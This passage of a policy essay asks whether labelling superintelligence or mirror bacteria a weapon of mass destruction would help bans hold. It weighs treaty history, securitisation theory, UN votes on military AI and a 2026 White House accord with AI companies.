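Critics of the shutdown said it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, but a company that can lose its main product overnight under an unpublished standard has good reason to ask for the standard to be published.

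### Whether the WMD label makes bans hold

A defender of the label could answer that these were small or hasty uses of it, and that it works best in treaties. On this view, states keep their promises about weapons of mass destruction because breaking them carries so much stigma.

The Soviet Union provides the hardest test. It was one of the three governments that the Biological Weapons Convention names as keepers of its official documents. While the convention was still new, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. It did much of the work on a greatly expanded weapons programme. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, a disease the Soviet Union had publicly helped to eradicate. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, one of its plants could have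 made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, reached Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued in breach of the convention. Many of the people involved seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, they could not confirm that the United States had stopped.

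The stigma did have some effect. Soviet leaders hid the programme to avoid being seen breaking the ban, and a hidden weapon is of little use as a threat, as Kahn's doomsday machine illustrates. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. But one of the two most powerful states in the world committed the most serious violation of the treaty, and continued it for nearly two decades.

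Other bans suggest that the label does not decide whether a ban works. Chemical weapons are also WMD, but their treaty has inspectors, who confirmed in July 2023 that states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But inspections have limits. Investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined the treaty in 2013. Nuclear weapons are the best-known WMD, yet the main treaty on them lets five states keep theirs while they negotiate about disarmament. Bans have also succeeded without the label. In 1995 states prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and no use in war has been confirmed since.

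Blinding lasers may have been easy to give up because they were not very useful. The same is partly true of biological weapons for the United States, which already had a large nuclear arsenal when it renounced them in 1969. There are too few cases to separate the causes, but they fit the simple explanation that a ban holds when rivals can check on each other or do not much want the weapon. Mirror bacteria meet the second condition, but superintelligence currently meets neither. The companies and states that could build it want to do so and have no agreed way to inspect each other, and calling it a WMD would not give them one.

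### Securitisation and threats to humanity

The label might still help states to want the same thing. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), examines how that happens. On their account, a president or other authority who calls something a threat to survival succeeds only if the relevant audience, perhaps a parliament or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would normally reject. The danger need not be real. Wæver generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and change their minds.

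Nathan Alexander Sears, a political scientist who studied existential threats, asked why states have so rarely taken exceptional measures against dangers that could destroy humanity, if presenting a danger as a threat to survival is so powerful. He called this failure to act "macrosecuritisation failure", from a term Buzan and Wæver had used for threats on a scale larger than the state. He argued that leaders can see the danger either as a common threat to humanity, which requires the great powers to restrain themselves together, or as the risk that an enemy will gain the advantage. When rivalry is intense, they tend to believe the second account, and without agreement among the great powers, states do not take exceptional measures.

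The first attempt to control atomic energy failed even though both sides agreed that atomic war would be terrible. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would then give up its bombs. Soviet leaders wanted the bombs destroyed first and saw the plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly. The two countries could not agree on which side would have to trust the other, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

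If Sears was right, "weapon" is an awkward word for a danger to everyone, because people will ask whose weapon it is. A government that hears that superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever built may conclude that nobody should have it, or that it has to build it before its rivals do. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for states to sabotage each other's projects starts from the fear that a rival will build it first. "Accident" or "loss of control" describes the danger less vividly but gives each side less reason to think it would win.

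Warnings can also draw terrorists' attention to a weapon. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda started a small programme, which achieved little. Public warnings about mirror life carry the same risk, though warning that the organism would kill its owner makes it less appealing as a weapon.

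Stigma and urgency also have benefits. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many historians partly credit a taboo that makes nuclear weapons seem different in kind from other arms. Urgency brings funding. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, annual US spending on civilian biodefence rose from under a billion dollars to several billion. Some of it paid for vaccines and stockpiles that would also help against a natural epidemic.

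The money also increased the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous agents, even though the FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax had been a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that the number of published papers on anthrax and Ebola had grown after Congress tightened the security rules, which counts against the fear that such rules stop research. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much grant money as before, and researchers left the field more often.

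Fear of prosecution can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, told his university that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and he later went to prison. The jury convicted him mostly of financial offences and of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit, so his conviction was not simply a punishment for reporting a problem. But another scientist who found a vial missing might hesitate to report it.

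A label also loses force as officials apply it to more things. If fentanyl and a pressure cooker filled with explosives are weapons of mass destruction, the term no longer means that a danger is exceptional. Officials may also use a label against people they are in dispute with. In March 2026 the US Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that News Anyway says governments usually reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge suspended the designation, though an appeals court declined to do so in a parallel case. A label that included the word "extinction" would be even more powerful if used against a company, a university or a rival country's laboratories.

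Finally, fewer countries would vote for a label if it covered a whole field. China Radio International reported that in December 2026 the General Assembly again passed, by a large majority, a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. China's foreign ministry said that barriers in science and technology went against what people wanted. China has an interest in saying so, as the main target of American chip controls, but many poorer countries also worry that rules against weapons will keep them from medicines, seeds and software. They might oppose a ban on genetic technology even if they supported one on mirror bacteria.

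### Measures that do without the label

Several recent efforts to control AI do not depend on calling it a WMD. The UN has voted on some of them, so their support can be compared with support for the general resolution on new weapons.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of WMD (2023) | 180 | 3 | 1 |
| AI in the military domain (2025) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
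| AI in nuclear command (2025) | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Support falls as the subject gets closer to weapons that powerful states have, since it is easy to oppose a weapon that nobody has described. Russia co-sponsored the 2026 text against unnamed new WMD, but a year earlier it had voted against both AI resolutions. Belarus, which sponsored the item on new weapons, abstained on military AI.

The resolution on nuclear command is the most specific. Its supporters demanded "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until states eliminate those weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.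 The committee vote a few weeks earlier was almost the same. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives it as 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions.

Some of the opponents had already accepted the main demand, which was to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that they would do so, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. The vote suggests that these governments prefer to make such promises themselves, without other states defining or supervising them. It does not show that they want software to control their missiles. In December 2026, 75 states repeated the call for human control at the first conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

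General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and they compete for attention and money. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that the UN's shortage of cash made delegations consider carefully the cost of their proposals. But a specific text at least gives journalists and parliaments something to check with a defence ministry, such as whether a human makes the decision to launch. They could not usefully ask whether the ministry is preventing unidentified new weapons of mass destruction.

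Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, are a middle case. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on them in the autumn of 2026. Campaigners got this support by describing machines that attack without a human decision, and did not need to claim that the machines could end humanity. But states have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no treaty.

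The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised and Browne signed, asks for much more. It concerns what people may build, so it avoids the problem of intent. Over 100,000 people with very different politics have signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, but no government is known to have adopted it. The states that could enforce a ban are competing with each other in the way Sears described.

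President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the leading figures of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it includes many of the firms that would have to change their behaviour. According to the Associated Press and other reports, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company could drop out if it thought a competitor was getting ahead.

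Outside auditors could still provide regular independent inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention has always lacked. Their value depends on what the auditors may see and whether they may publish it. The government also has stronger tools than the accord suggests. In June it stopped two models within a day under existing export law, and in July it ended federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Congress could make the audits compulsory and set the tests a model must pass before release, without deciding whether AI is a weapon.
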